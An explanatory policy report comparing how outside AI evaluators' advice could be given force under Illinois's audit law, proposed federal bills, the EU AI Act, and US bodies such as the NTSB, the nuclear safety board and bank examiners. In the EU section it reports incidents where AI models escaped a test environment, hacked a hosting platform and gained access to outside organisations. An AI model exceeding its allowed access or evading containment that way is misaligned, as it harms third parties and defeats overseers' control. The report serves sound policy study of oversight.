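This access could help answer questions that evaluators have had to leave open. When METR reviewed the testing of gpt-oss, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds in advance but did not share them. An Illinois auditor checking how a company defines its thresholds could probably demand to see them and evidence of when the company set them.

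At the end of the audit, the auditor signs a report stating whether the developer has "substantially complied". The report must describe any material deviation from Section 10 and explain the reasons for it. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including how the company has empowered the senior staff responsible for them. If there are deviations, the auditor adds recommendations, which the Act defines as advice on improving the developer's "policies and processes for ensuring compliance". These recommendations need not address whether a model is safe to release.

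### What follows an adverse report

Under the accord, bad news goes to the board, while the Illinois rules on audit reports mention the public and the state but not the board.

| After the reviewer finds a fault | White House accord | Illinois law |
|---|---|---|
| Who is told | The independent board committee | The developer, then the public, the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general |
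| Who must answer | No specific duty | No specific duty, though the auditor's report must explain each material deviation |
| Who must fix it | The company, with the internal team and board committee making sure it does | No duty to follow the auditor's advice, but the developer must still comply with Section 10 |
| What is published | No requirement to publish anything | A summary and a redacted copy of the report, within 30 days after the developer receives it |
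| Penalty | None | For listed violations, up to $1 million the first time and $3 million each time after that |

If the developer's framework promises continuous monitoring but its monitoring software misses its agents' overnight activity, the developer has broken the law by failing to comply with its framework. The attorney general can sue for a penalty, even if no auditor noticed the problem. The audit report would be useful evidence, but it does not trigger a penalty by itself. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act.

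If the framework promises only "appropriate monitoring", the auditor might conclude that the developer had substantially complied, even while criticising the software.

The Act does not give the state power in either case to order a repair, hold back a model or demand an early second audit. The attorney general might be able to seek such an order under another law, since the Act leaves existing remedies in place. The Act forbids large developers to deploy a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement, but that statement contains names, addresses, owners and contacts. The penalty for failing to file it is $1,000 a day.

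A developer could also respond to a bad report by weakening its framework. It would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so customers and reporters could see the change. Changing the framework would not excuse the earlier breach, but it would make the next audit easier to pass.

The fines are small for companies of this size. Even a developer that only just qualifies, with annual revenue of $500 million, would pay at most 0.2% of that for a first violation. Companies may worry more about an unfavourable report on their own websites, especially if business customers read it before renewing a contract.

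But the developer, not the auditor, publishes the report and makes the redactions. It may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and it must describe the kind of material it removed and why. Much of what Anthropic removed from METR's assessment of its research speed would probably have qualified as trade secrets. The attorney general receives the redacted version too, and the audit rules do not entitle the state to the full report even if it asks. The state may sometimes get the full report anyway, for instance in a lawsuit, and the Act exempts that copy from public records requests.

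The Illinois law shares one weakness with the accord's deadlines, because it sets no date for finishing an audit. A developer must hire an auditor annually, but the 30 days for publication start only when the developer receives the report. However, failing to have an audit performed is a violation, so a developer that postponed the work indefinitely would risk a fine.

### Passing an audit while refusing advice

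The auditor checks only whether a developer followed the law and its own framework, so the developer can reject an evaluator's safety advice and still pass the audit.

In the earlier example, an evaluator wanted a biology test repeated with stronger prompting because it had used only plain questions. Suppose the developer's framework commits it to test each new model's knowledge of dangerous viruses, add safeguards if the model scores 70% or more, ask an outside evaluator to review the test, and have a safety committee consider the results before release. The new model scores 66%. The committee reads the evaluator's recommendation, decides that repeating the test isn't worth the delay, and approves the release without extra safeguards.

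When the auditor arrives, perhaps months after the launch, the records show that the company ran the test, applied its threshold, consulted an evaluator and held the committee meeting, so the company has complied. The auditor might privately agree with the evaluator that the test was too easy, but can still truthfully sign the report. The public may never learn about the disagreement, because when a large developer releases a model, Illinois requires it to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but not what they recommended.

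If the developer had also promised in its framework to carry out evaluators' urgent recommendations before release, refusing to repeat the test would breach the framework, and the attorney general could seek a fine. A company can therefore use the Illinois law to make outside advice binding on itself.

A developer also has a good reason to avoid specific promises in its framework. Each one gives the auditor something to check and the attorney general something to enforce, whereas a promise to "take outside advice into account" is almost impossible to break. The law may therefore encourage developers to write vaguer frameworks. Publishing the frameworks counters this somewhat, because customers and critics can compare them, but they would have to care about the difference.

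The law restricts what a developer may claim. If the company in the example announced that it had followed all its evaluators' advice, it could face a penalty for a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The same rule could apply to public claims about the White House accord. If a signatory falsely announced that its board committee had made sure a dangerous fault was repaired, Illinois might be able to penalise the statement but not the broken promise.

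### California, New York and the federal proposals

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to disclose their use of outside evaluators but do not require an audit. Under SB 53, a large developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and report the extent of outside evaluators' involvement when it releases a model. New York's amended law uses the same basic template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies the Illinois law's annual audit as a notable difference from both laws. None of the three laws would require the developer in the virus example to repeat the test.

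Congress has considered a broader kind of audit. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, put their names to a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Under Section 112, licensed "independent verification organizations" would check compliance, as in Illinois, but would also assess whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and precautions were adequate.

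The draft defines adequate precautions as those that ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the size and probability of both. In the virus example, a verifier could find that the developer had followed its framework but that the framework was inadequate because it relied on plain questions. Allowing that finding brings the audit much closer to an evaluator's recommendation.

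It would also be much harder to carry out. The verifier would have to weigh, say, the medical research a model might speed up against a small chance that the model helps someone start an epidemic. Two competent organisations could easily disagree, and developers would have an incentive to hire the more lenient one. A licensing authority might limit this if it could withdraw a careless verifier's licence.

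Verifiers would submit their reports under section 112, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would analyse them as part of its work on guidelines and best practices. Those guidelines would be voluntary, so a developer would not have to change anything after an adverse assessment unless a separate enforcement rule required it. The draft also has a section on the "federalization" of state laws about developing AI models, which could affect the Illinois audit.

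Congress has not enacted the draft. Trahan has since proposed a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to Hashim and colleagues, Obernolte co-led the original version but has not formally joined the new one, though Trahan says they are still talking. The bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have independent verification organisations evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. It would not set binding federal safety standards or override stronger state laws.

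The regulator's power to block a model would do the most to strengthen an evaluator's advice. If a verifier recommended repeating the virus test and the developer refused, the regulator could side with the verifier and stop the release. The recommendation would still not be binding by itself, because the regulator would have to decide that the model was dangerous. Without federal standards to apply, the regulator might have to argue this separately for each model.

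Two other bills from the same week would go further. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model is released, and independent organisations would again do the evaluation. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before they are deployed internally or externally. The commerce secretary could block models that seemed unacceptably dangerous, but most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

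None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them in the next Congress.

If Congress required independent audits, developers might not have to undergo separate federal and Illinois audits. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own rules if the federal requirements for audits and incident reporting are at least substantially equivalent. The White House accord is unlikely to qualify because it is voluntary and its four layers do not include incident reporting.

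The administration has also considered a standards body run by the industry. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may permit AI companies to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. American stockbrokers have one, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes rules for its members and can fine or expel them. But federal law requires most brokers to join it. Without a similar statute, an AI body could discipline only the companies that chose to join, and they could leave. The companies' five December commitments did not include creating such a body.

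Even a voluntary body might influence what Illinois enforces, because the state requires developers' frameworks to describe how they incorporate industry-consensus best practices. The body could adopt a standard that developers should answer every evaluator's recommendation in writing. If a company included that standard in its framework, an auditor would have to check for the answers, and the attorney general could seek a fine if the company had not written them.

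## The European Union's power to act on evaluations

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can ask a developer to add safeguards or withdraw a model, and can fine it for refusing. Illinois can fine a developer for breaking the developer's own framework, but its audit law doesn't let the state order a safer model. The Commission's powers come from the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, and took effect on August 2, 2026. By early December, the Commission was known to have used only its mildest power under the act, which is to demand information.

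### What the Code of Practice requires

The Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Under Article 55, these developers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains in more detail how to do this. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that signing the Code is voluntary but brings a "presumption of conformity", so regulators assume that a company following the Code is complying with the Act. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and companies that don't sign have to show compliance another way.

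Appendix 3.5 of the Code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models, as quoted by GovAI. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, a developer is exempt if its model is already proven comparably safe, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. A developer must give any outside evaluators it uses adequate access, which can include the model's internal numbers, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Most evaluators have had much less access than this.

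Developers report the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, they must submit a Model Report before release, which includes information on external evaluations. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), this report includes any available reports from the evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, or a justification for not using evaluators. The developer must also describe how it decided to proceed, including whether and how the evaluators' input informed that decision.

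Signatories do not have to adopt an evaluator's recommendations or answer each one. A developer could write that it had considered the evaluator's report and still judged the risk acceptable. The AI Office would see that explanation, but the evaluator and the public might not, because the Code requires at most a published summary of the Model Report.

Some advice is still hard to refuse because it matches something the Code already requires. In the virus example, the evaluator wanted the developer to repeat a biology test with stronger prompting. The Code requires signatories to use state-of-the-art methods for drawing out a model's abilities, so that tests don't underestimate what a malicious user could achieve. A developer that asked only plain questions may have fallen short of the Code whether or not anyone advised it to do more, and the evaluator's report would be evidence of that. If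 the evaluator had recommended delaying the launch by a month, the developer could point out that the Code doesn't require such a delay.

### From a warning to an order

National authorities enforce much of the AI Act, but the law firm Orrick (2024) explains that only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission has several powers, each with its own legal test.

| Power | Legal test |
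|---|---|
| Alert from the scientific panel (Article 90) | The panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it qualifies as a model with systemic risk |
| Request for information (Article 91) | The Commission needs the information to assess compliance, and states its legal basis, purpose and deadline |
| Evaluation by the Commission (Article 92) | The information already gathered is insufficient to assess compliance, or the Commission is investigating systemic risks at EU level |
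| Request for measures (Article 93) | The measure is "necessary and appropriate"; to request risk mitigation, the Commission's evaluation must also have raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk at EU level |
| Fine (Article 101) | The developer intentionally or negligently broke the Act, or failed to comply with a request for information, model access or measures |

Suppose the model in the virus example is about to go on sale in Europe. It scored 66%, just under its developer's threshold of 70%, and the developer has refused to repeat the test. The AI Office receives the Model Report, but the Act doesn't require its approval, so the launch goes ahead unless officials intervene. Before they can intervene, they have to notice the disagreement in a long technical document and decide whether to pursue it.

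The evaluator could also approach the AI Office directly. Mätzler mentions in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office has launched a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool. An evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement might still hesitate to use them.

The scientific panel could give the warning more weight. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) says that the Commission appointed the panel's 60 independent experts in June. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that an alert needs a simple majority and must set out the reasons and relevant facts. Some members might doubt that a score of 66% on plain questions points to a concrete risk. The Commission may decline to act on an alert, and it can also investigate without one.

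If officials pursue the matter, they can begin with an informal "structured dialogue" or immediately make a formal request for the test records. They then decide whether to evaluate the model themselves. An evaluation would let the Commission run the test the evaluator had recommended, without having to persuade the developer to do it.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the terms for such an evaluation. The Commission may demand the same access as the developer's own employees, including source code and model weights, and may require the developer to turn off logging that could track the Commission's work. It may appoint independent experts. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. The evaluator who first raised the concern might therefore be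 a poor candidate, though the Commission could appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

Suppose the experts give the model worked examples and repeated attempts, and it now scores 78%. That exceeds the developer's own threshold, but the Act sets no pass mark, so officials have to decide whether the result raises a serious and substantiated concern under the European Commission's *Article 93*. If it does, they may ask for mitigation, such as a filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses. An outside evaluator's report cannot meet this test by itself, because the concern must come from the Commission's own evaluation.

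Officials may instead ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The wording for these harsher measures is looser, since it doesn't mention a prior evaluation and requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate. But EU law generally requires officials to act proportionately, so the Commission would struggle to defend a recall if a filter would have been enough. A recall would also do little about a model like gpt-oss, whose users already have copies.

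Under *Article 93*, the developer can try to avoid a formal request by offering commitments during the structured dialogue. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them legally binding. A promise to repeat the biology test for every new model would then be enforceable, even though the evaluator's original advice was not.

The Act calls these measures "requests", but a developer that refuses one risks a fine. The maximum is 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, far more than Illinois can fine a developer. The Commission must first give the developer its preliminary findings and at least 21 days to reply. It then decides whether to impose a fine and how large, and the developer can challenge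 the decision at the EU's Court of Justice.

All this could take months, while customers use the model. The implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. To do so, the Commission must find an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It must also find, on a first look at the evidence, that the developer has broken the Act. This is the closest the European rules come to a release hold. An outside evaluator's report could carry more weight here than under Article 93, because the Commission need not do its own evaluation first. But the report would have to show a likely breach of the law as well as a danger, and officials would have to receive it early enough to act before the launch.

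### What the Commission has done since August

The EU delayed other parts of the AI Act in 2026, but not these powers. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products to August 2028. Developers of general-purpose models had already had a year to prepare, because their duties began in August 2025. For models released before their duties began, the Act gives developers until August 2027 to comply. Claude Opus 4 qualifies for this extra time, but gpt-oss does not, because it was released three days after the cut-off.

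The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission used them to ask some developers of the most advanced models about their security, how much access they give external evaluators, and how they take outside safety recommendations into account. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one, and a fine if it ignores that too.

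These requests create something like a loose duty to respond. A company has to tell the Commission how it handles outside advice in general, but does not have to answer each recommendation. The Commission is not known to have published any of the companies' answers, so the evaluators who gave the advice may never learn what the company said about it.

Public attention soon turned to two incidents from the summer, in which OpenAI's models escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and a Claude model gained access to three outside organisations during testing. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on September 11 that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". The scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on October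 9, according to the European Commission's page about the panel. The panel is not known to have issued an alert.

In mid-October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), the companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests.

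*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. There is no public record of an Article 92 evaluation, a request for measures under Article 93 or a fine against any developer of a general-purpose model.

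Four months is a short time to complete such a case, so the lack of fines is weak evidence of whether the Commission is willing to impose them. There is also little evidence of how it would treat an evaluator's advice, because the investigations followed incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed, and neither investigation is known to have begun with an outside recommendation that a company refused.

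Staffing will limit how many such disputes the Commission can take up. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The unit could probably run several investigations at once on the scale of METR's research-speed assessment at Anthropic, but not one for every recommendation a developer declines.

### Whether the powers reach models still in testing

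The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic may also settle how early the Commission can intervene. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, and lawyers cited by Constantin argue that the Act therefore does not cover them. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

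The lawyers' reading follows the wording of the exemption more closely. But the Commission's view also makes sense, because a developer has to do much of its risk assessment before release for it to be useful. If a company sells a model after testing it carelessly, officials could treat the careless testing as part of a breach that continued after the launch. That argument would be much weaker for a model the company never released.

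Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4 even internally, and Anthropic never sold that version. If the lawyers are right about the exemption, the Commission could not have enforced similar advice about a model used only by the company's own staff.

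## A duty to answer: US accident investigators and the nuclear safety board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates US transport accidents, and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board advises on safety at US nuclear weapons sites. When either board sends a recommendation to the government department responsible, the head of that department must answer publicly and give reasons for any refusal. Neither board can order a repair or fine a company for ignoring its advice, whereas the European Commission can fine a developer that refuses to make a model safer.

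### How the NTSB issues and closes a recommendation

The NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and the more serious accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. It began in 1967 as part of the Transportation Department, but Congress made it independent in 1974 and authorised it to evaluate the government's safety agencies. According to the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), it had 416 employees in September 2025 and had issued 15,682 recommendations to more than 2,500 recipients.

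A recommendation usually identifies a specific problem and how to correct it. The NTSB addresses it to whoever is best able to act, such as a regulator, an airline, a manufacturer or a trade union. The NTSB can issue a recommendation before an investigation ends. If delay could lead to imminent loss of life in a similar accident, it marks the recommendation "urgent".

In September 2022, for example, a seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay, Washington, killing all ten people aboard. A lock ring was missing from the controls in its tail, and a part had unscrewed in flight. The NTSB made three recommendations to the manufacturer, De Havilland Canada. The company told mechanics to replace the ring whenever they disassembled or repaired the part, warned operators about unapproved seals, and wrote clearer assembly instructions. The NTSB closed the recommendations in April 2026. Closing one "usually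 takes several years", according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page.

Every recommendation starts out as "Open—Await Response". The NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* asks recipients to reply within 90 days, or 30 if the matter is urgent, with their plans and a timeline. After that it wants an update at least once a year. NTSB staff analyse each reply, and the board members approve a label, which anyone can look up in a public database. The NTSB's *Status Explanation* defines more than a dozen labels, including these:

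| Label | When the NTSB uses it |
|---|---|
| Open—Acceptable Response | The recipient plans to do what the NTSB asked |
| Open—Unacceptable Response | The recipient disagrees or is moving too slowly, and the NTSB wants it to reconsider |
| Closed—Acceptable Action | The recipient has done what the NTSB asked |
| Closed—Acceptable Alternate Action | The recipient has achieved the same aim another way |
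| Closed—Reconsidered | The recipient has convinced the NTSB that it should not have to act |
| Closed—Unacceptable Action | The recipient still refuses, and the NTSB sees no point in arguing further |
| Closed—Unacceptable Action/No Response Received | The recipient never replied |

The recipient can persuade the NTSB that the recipient's view is correct, but the NTSB decides whether the response was good enough. Because the NTSB makes that decision and its database has one entry for each recommendation, this system avoids conflicting counts like those for gpt-oss.

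### Who has to reply

Section 1135 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Transportation to respond in writing within 90 days of receiving an NTSB recommendation, a deadline that is only a request for most other recipients. The Secretary must state whether the department intends to adopt the recommendation in full, in part, or not at all. The response must include a timetable for anything the department plans to adopt and detailed reasons for anything it refuses. The NTSB must publish both the recommendation and the response online, free of charge. For recommendations about airlines, the Secretary must also send Congress an annual report that covers refusals and unfinished work and explains any missed deadlines.

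The duty extends to advice for the department's own regulators, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA). It doesn't cover private companies, states, unions or foreign governments, so De Havilland could have ignored all three recommendations without breaking section 1135. In the 2024 fiscal year, NTSB staff wrote 20 follow-up letters to recipients who had not responded, according to the agency's *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request*. AI developers are private companies too, so section 1135 is a precedent only for making their regulators answer.

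The section also sets no penalty for a late reply. By 2008, the FRA was taking an average of 198 days to respond, more than twice the limit.

Even so, the duty can produce a useful record of a disagreement. In 2019 the NTSB asked the FAA to define "aerial work" and "aerial photography" in its regulations, because operators were trying to exploit an exception meant for working flights. The FAA replied that it had already revised its guidance and that keeping the terms flexible was better for safety. The NTSB closed the recommendation in 2025, classifying the FAA's response as unacceptable. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* prints the request, the FAA's reasons and the NTSB's answer together, as Congress has required for such refusals since 2024, so readers can judge who was right.

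### What the acceptance rate leaves out

In 2019 the NTSB said that recipients act favourably on more than 80% of its recommendations. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) lists similar rates, between 80.5% and 82.5%, for every year from 1988 to 2008.

The NTSB calculated the rate by dividing the number of responses it judged acceptable by the total it judged either acceptable or unacceptable. In one count from the 2000s, 4,900 of 5,996 responses from federal transportation agencies were acceptable, or 82%. The calculation included open recommendations, so an acceptable plan counted as much as finished work. It left out recommendations that the NTSB had reconsidered or replaced, or whose recipients had not yet replied.

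The NTSB doesn't appear to have published an official rate for 2025, but its annual report lists 113 recommendations closed as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable. That makes 90% of the closed cases. For the Transportation Department's agencies and the Coast Guard, it was 36 out of 43, or 84%. (The NTSB's website has lower totals for the year, 67 and 9, which would make the overall rate 88%.)

These percentages make the recipients look more compliant than they are, because they exclude open recommendations and the NTSB can keep a dispute open for years before it gives up. At the end of 2025, those same agencies had 197 open recommendations with responses labelled unacceptable, over five times as many as the NTSB had closed successfully with them that year.

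Journalists have used the NTSB's records to produce less flattering counts. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* examined 25 years of recommendations to the FAA and found that nearly a quarter had either been closed as unacceptable or been replaced by a new one after another crash. Trains.com's *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) reports a journalism centre's finding that the FRA had acted on only 5 of 81 recommendations. Neither count is comparable with the official rate, but outsiders could make them only because the NTSB publishes its recommendations and the status of each.

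The effect of the labels themselves is harder to judge. The NTSB attributes its influence to its reputation for objectivity and thoroughness, which is plausible, but a manufacturer whose aircraft has just killed ten people has strong reasons to fix it whatever label the NTSB applies.

### Fifty years of advice on train control

Positive train control automatically brakes a train if the driver misses a signal or goes too fast. The NTSB first recommended this kind of technology after two commuter trains collided in Darien, Connecticut, in 1969, killing four people and injuring 43, according to its *Testimony on Amtrak* (2019). The board put train control on its first "Most Wanted List" of safety improvements in 1990.

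In 1994 the FRA told Congress that it would spend four years identifying high-risk lines, and would require train control wherever a cost-benefit analysis supported it. The NTSB replied that unless the FRA counted all the benefits, "there may never be a favorable finding". It objected in particular to an estimate that train control would save only $34.5 million a year through better safety. In another letter, the NTSB argued that a single serious passenger crash would probably cost more than that.

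In February 1996, eleven people died when two passenger trains collided near Silver Spring, Maryland. The NTSB recommended that CSX, which owned the track, install positive train control. Congress later asked for an updated economic analysis, which the FRA delivered in August 2004 as *Benefits and Costs of Positive Train Control*. When Congress began drafting legislation, the NTSB still rated progress as "Acceptable response – progressing slowly".

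On September 12, 2008, a commuter train driver in Chatsworth, California, missed a red signal while texting and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The Belfer Center's *Positive Train Control* credits the crash with pushing Congress to pass a law that year requiring railroads to install train control by the end of 2015. Congress then extended the deadline to 2018, and to 2020 for some railroads. They met that deadline, and in January 2021 the NTSB (2021) announced that it would close the CSX recommendation as "acceptable action", almost 25 years after the Silver Spring crash. By then it had investigated 154 accidents that train control could have prevented, which killed 305 people.

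The FRA had a reasonable case for caution, since train control was expensive and railroads could have spent the money on other safety work. The duty to respond could not settle that disagreement, because the FRA could satisfy it with a plan to study the costs, and the NTSB could not turn that plan into a requirement. Congress did require train control, with a deadline in law, after a crash it could not easily ignore. The NTSB's decades of evidence probably helped by giving lawmakers a specific remedy to adopt. But an acceptance rate counts the CSX recommendation as a success, just like one that a company adopts in a month.

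Something similar may be happening in aviation. After an Army helicopter and an airliner collided over Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the NTSB made urgent recommendations about the airspace around the airport, and the Transportation Secretary acted on them immediately. But the NTSB has spent two decades urging the use of ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the positions other aircraft broadcast, and the FAA had not required it when NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy testified about the crash. The Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation* describes a bill, the ROTOR Act, that would force the FAA to require it. The government can change the use of airspace near one airport much more easily than it can make aircraft owners across the country buy new equipment.

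Homendy asked Congress for help again in July 2026, six months after the NTSB finished its investigation and issued 50 recommendations. In WTOP's *NTSB chair pleads for urgency from Congress* (2026), she said the country was "no closer today" to addressing many of the safety gaps.

### How the nuclear board escalates a dispute

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in 1988. The law on the board's website (DNFSB, 2016) describes the Secretary of Energy as both "operator and regulator" of the sites the board reviews. The NTSB can ask the FAA to impose a rule on an airline, but the nuclear board has no separate regulator to turn to, so it has to persuade the official who runs the sites.

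To make up for this, Congress wrote a more demanding procedure than the NTSB's. Section 2286d of Title 42, the U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023), sets out these steps:

1. The board sends the Secretary a draft and allows 30 days for comments.
2. It publishes the final recommendation and invites the public to comment.
3. Within 45 days of publication, the Secretary accepts or rejects the recommendation, in whole or in part, and publishes the response. The board may allow up to 45 days more.
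4. If the Secretary rejects any of it, the board must reaffirm or revise the recommendation. The Secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, and must publish the reasons and report them to Congress.
5. The Secretary has 90 days to produce an implementation plan for whatever the department accepts, and a year to complete it. If the work takes longer, the Secretary must tell Congress why and when it will end.

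The Secretary may still refuse at the fourth step, unless the board says the recommendation concerns an imminent or severe threat to public health and safety. In that case it goes to the President, who decides whether to accept it after reviewing the Secretary's advice. The President and Congress also get a report if the Secretary finds a recommendation impracticable for budget reasons or because it would interfere with the supply of nuclear weapons. Classified information is left out of the public versions.

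Recommendation 2020-1, on the Energy Department's nuclear safety requirements, went through both rounds. The board issued it on February 21, 2020, and the Secretary accepted part of it on June 11. The board revised and reaffirmed it on June 1, 2021. By then Jennifer Granholm had become Secretary, and the Department of Energy's *Report on the Secretary of Energy’s Final Decision and Reasoning* (2021) is dated October. The exchange had taken about 20 months before any implementation plan was due. The longest delay was the board's, because the law sets no deadline for reaffirming a recommendation. But the Secretary was supposed to respond to the reaffirmation within 30 days, and the department's report came four months after it. In an earlier, faster dispute, the board reaffirmed Recommendation 2010-1 in April 2011, and the Department of Energy's *DOE Final Decision in Response to Recommendation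 2010–1* (2011) appeared two months later.

The department can also respond to a recommendation without settling the legal question behind it. In 2019 the board recommended that the Savannah River Site in South Carolina improve its ability to respond to a widespread release of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons. *DOE Report to Congress Steers Clear of DNFSB Battle* (Leone, 2020) reported that the board feared the department had rejected this because most of the people at risk were the department's own employees and contractors. The department avoided the legal question of whether the board's recommendations could cover them. If they could not, the board could recommend little about accidents that harmed only the people working at a site.

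That same year, the board had to demand that the department formally accept or reject its advice on the Pantex Plant in Texas, according to the Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor's *DNFSB Demands DOE Formally Accept or Reject Pantex Safety Recommendations* (2019). A duty to respond is easier to evade if the recipient can reply without accepting or rejecting the advice.

### Access by right, and advice after the accident

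NTSB investigators have a legal right to inspect wreckage and records, so an airline that disliked their last report cannot keep them out. AI evaluators such as METR have no such right. The nuclear board's right of access is less secure. Congress strengthened it in 2019 from "ready access" to "prompt and unfettered access", whatever hazard category the Energy Department gives a site. But private contractors run many of the facilities, and the U.S. Code requires them to cooperate only if their contracts provide for it or they consent.

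The NTSB's findings are also harder to dismiss because it usually reports after people have died. Investigators can point to the missing lock ring and the ten deaths, and the manufacturer would struggle to argue that the danger was hypothetical. AI evaluators mostly warn of disasters that have not happened, based on tests that a developer may reasonably dispute. The nuclear board is closer to their situation, because it tries to prevent accidents at sites that may never have had one.

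Slow answers are also more tolerable because investigators work after an accident. An aircraft type may fly for decades, so a reply within 90 days can still protect many passengers. By contrast, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than two weeks after Apollo received the first version it was given to test.

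## Bank examiners and drug advisory committees

American bank examiners report to agencies that can fine banks, and outside experts advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can reject drugs. Neither the examiners nor the experts can take these actions themselves, but the agencies' powers give their judgments a legal backing that the NTSB, the nuclear board and AI evaluators lack. Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to bank examiners, so what examiners can make a bank do is relevant here.

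### From an examiner's finding to an order

Three federal agencies supervise most American banks: the Federal Reserve, which is the central bank; the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which also insures deposits; and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury. They assign permanent teams of examiners to the largest banks, and some of these examiners work on the bank's premises. The teams meet senior managers regularly and read internal risk reports.

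A bank examiner who finds a serious problem can issue a "matter requiring attention", or MRA. The Miami Herald's *Factbox-How Trump's bank regulators are paring back supervision* describes MRAs as confidential directives to fix a problem or face possible enforcement. The Federal Reserve also issues "matters requiring immediate attention", or MRIAs, for more urgent problems.

| Measure | What it requires of the bank | Who normally sees it |
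|---|---|---|
| Supervisory observation | Nothing | The bank and its regulators |
| MRA or MRIA | Correct the problem | The bank and its regulators |
| Lower rating | No particular repair, but the bank may face limits on its business | The bank and its regulators |
| Memorandum of understanding | Make the changes it has agreed to, though a court can't enforce them | The bank and its regulators |
| Cease-and-desist order | Stop the practice and repair the damage, or face fines and court action | The public |
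| End of deposit insurance | Operate without federal insurance for new deposits | The public |

An MRA is not itself an enforceable order. OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) states that a bank must act on an MRA, but that failing to do so is not by itself an "unsafe or unsound practice", one of the main legal grounds for an order. To issue an order, the regulator has to show that the underlying problem is such a practice, or rely on another ground, such as a violation of law.

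A bank can contest a cease-and-desist order at a hearing. If the disputed practice is likely to make the bank insolvent before the hearing ends, the regulator can issue a temporary order. Some reckless practices carry fines of up to $25,000 a day, before adjustment for inflation.

### The 31 open findings at Silicon Valley Bank

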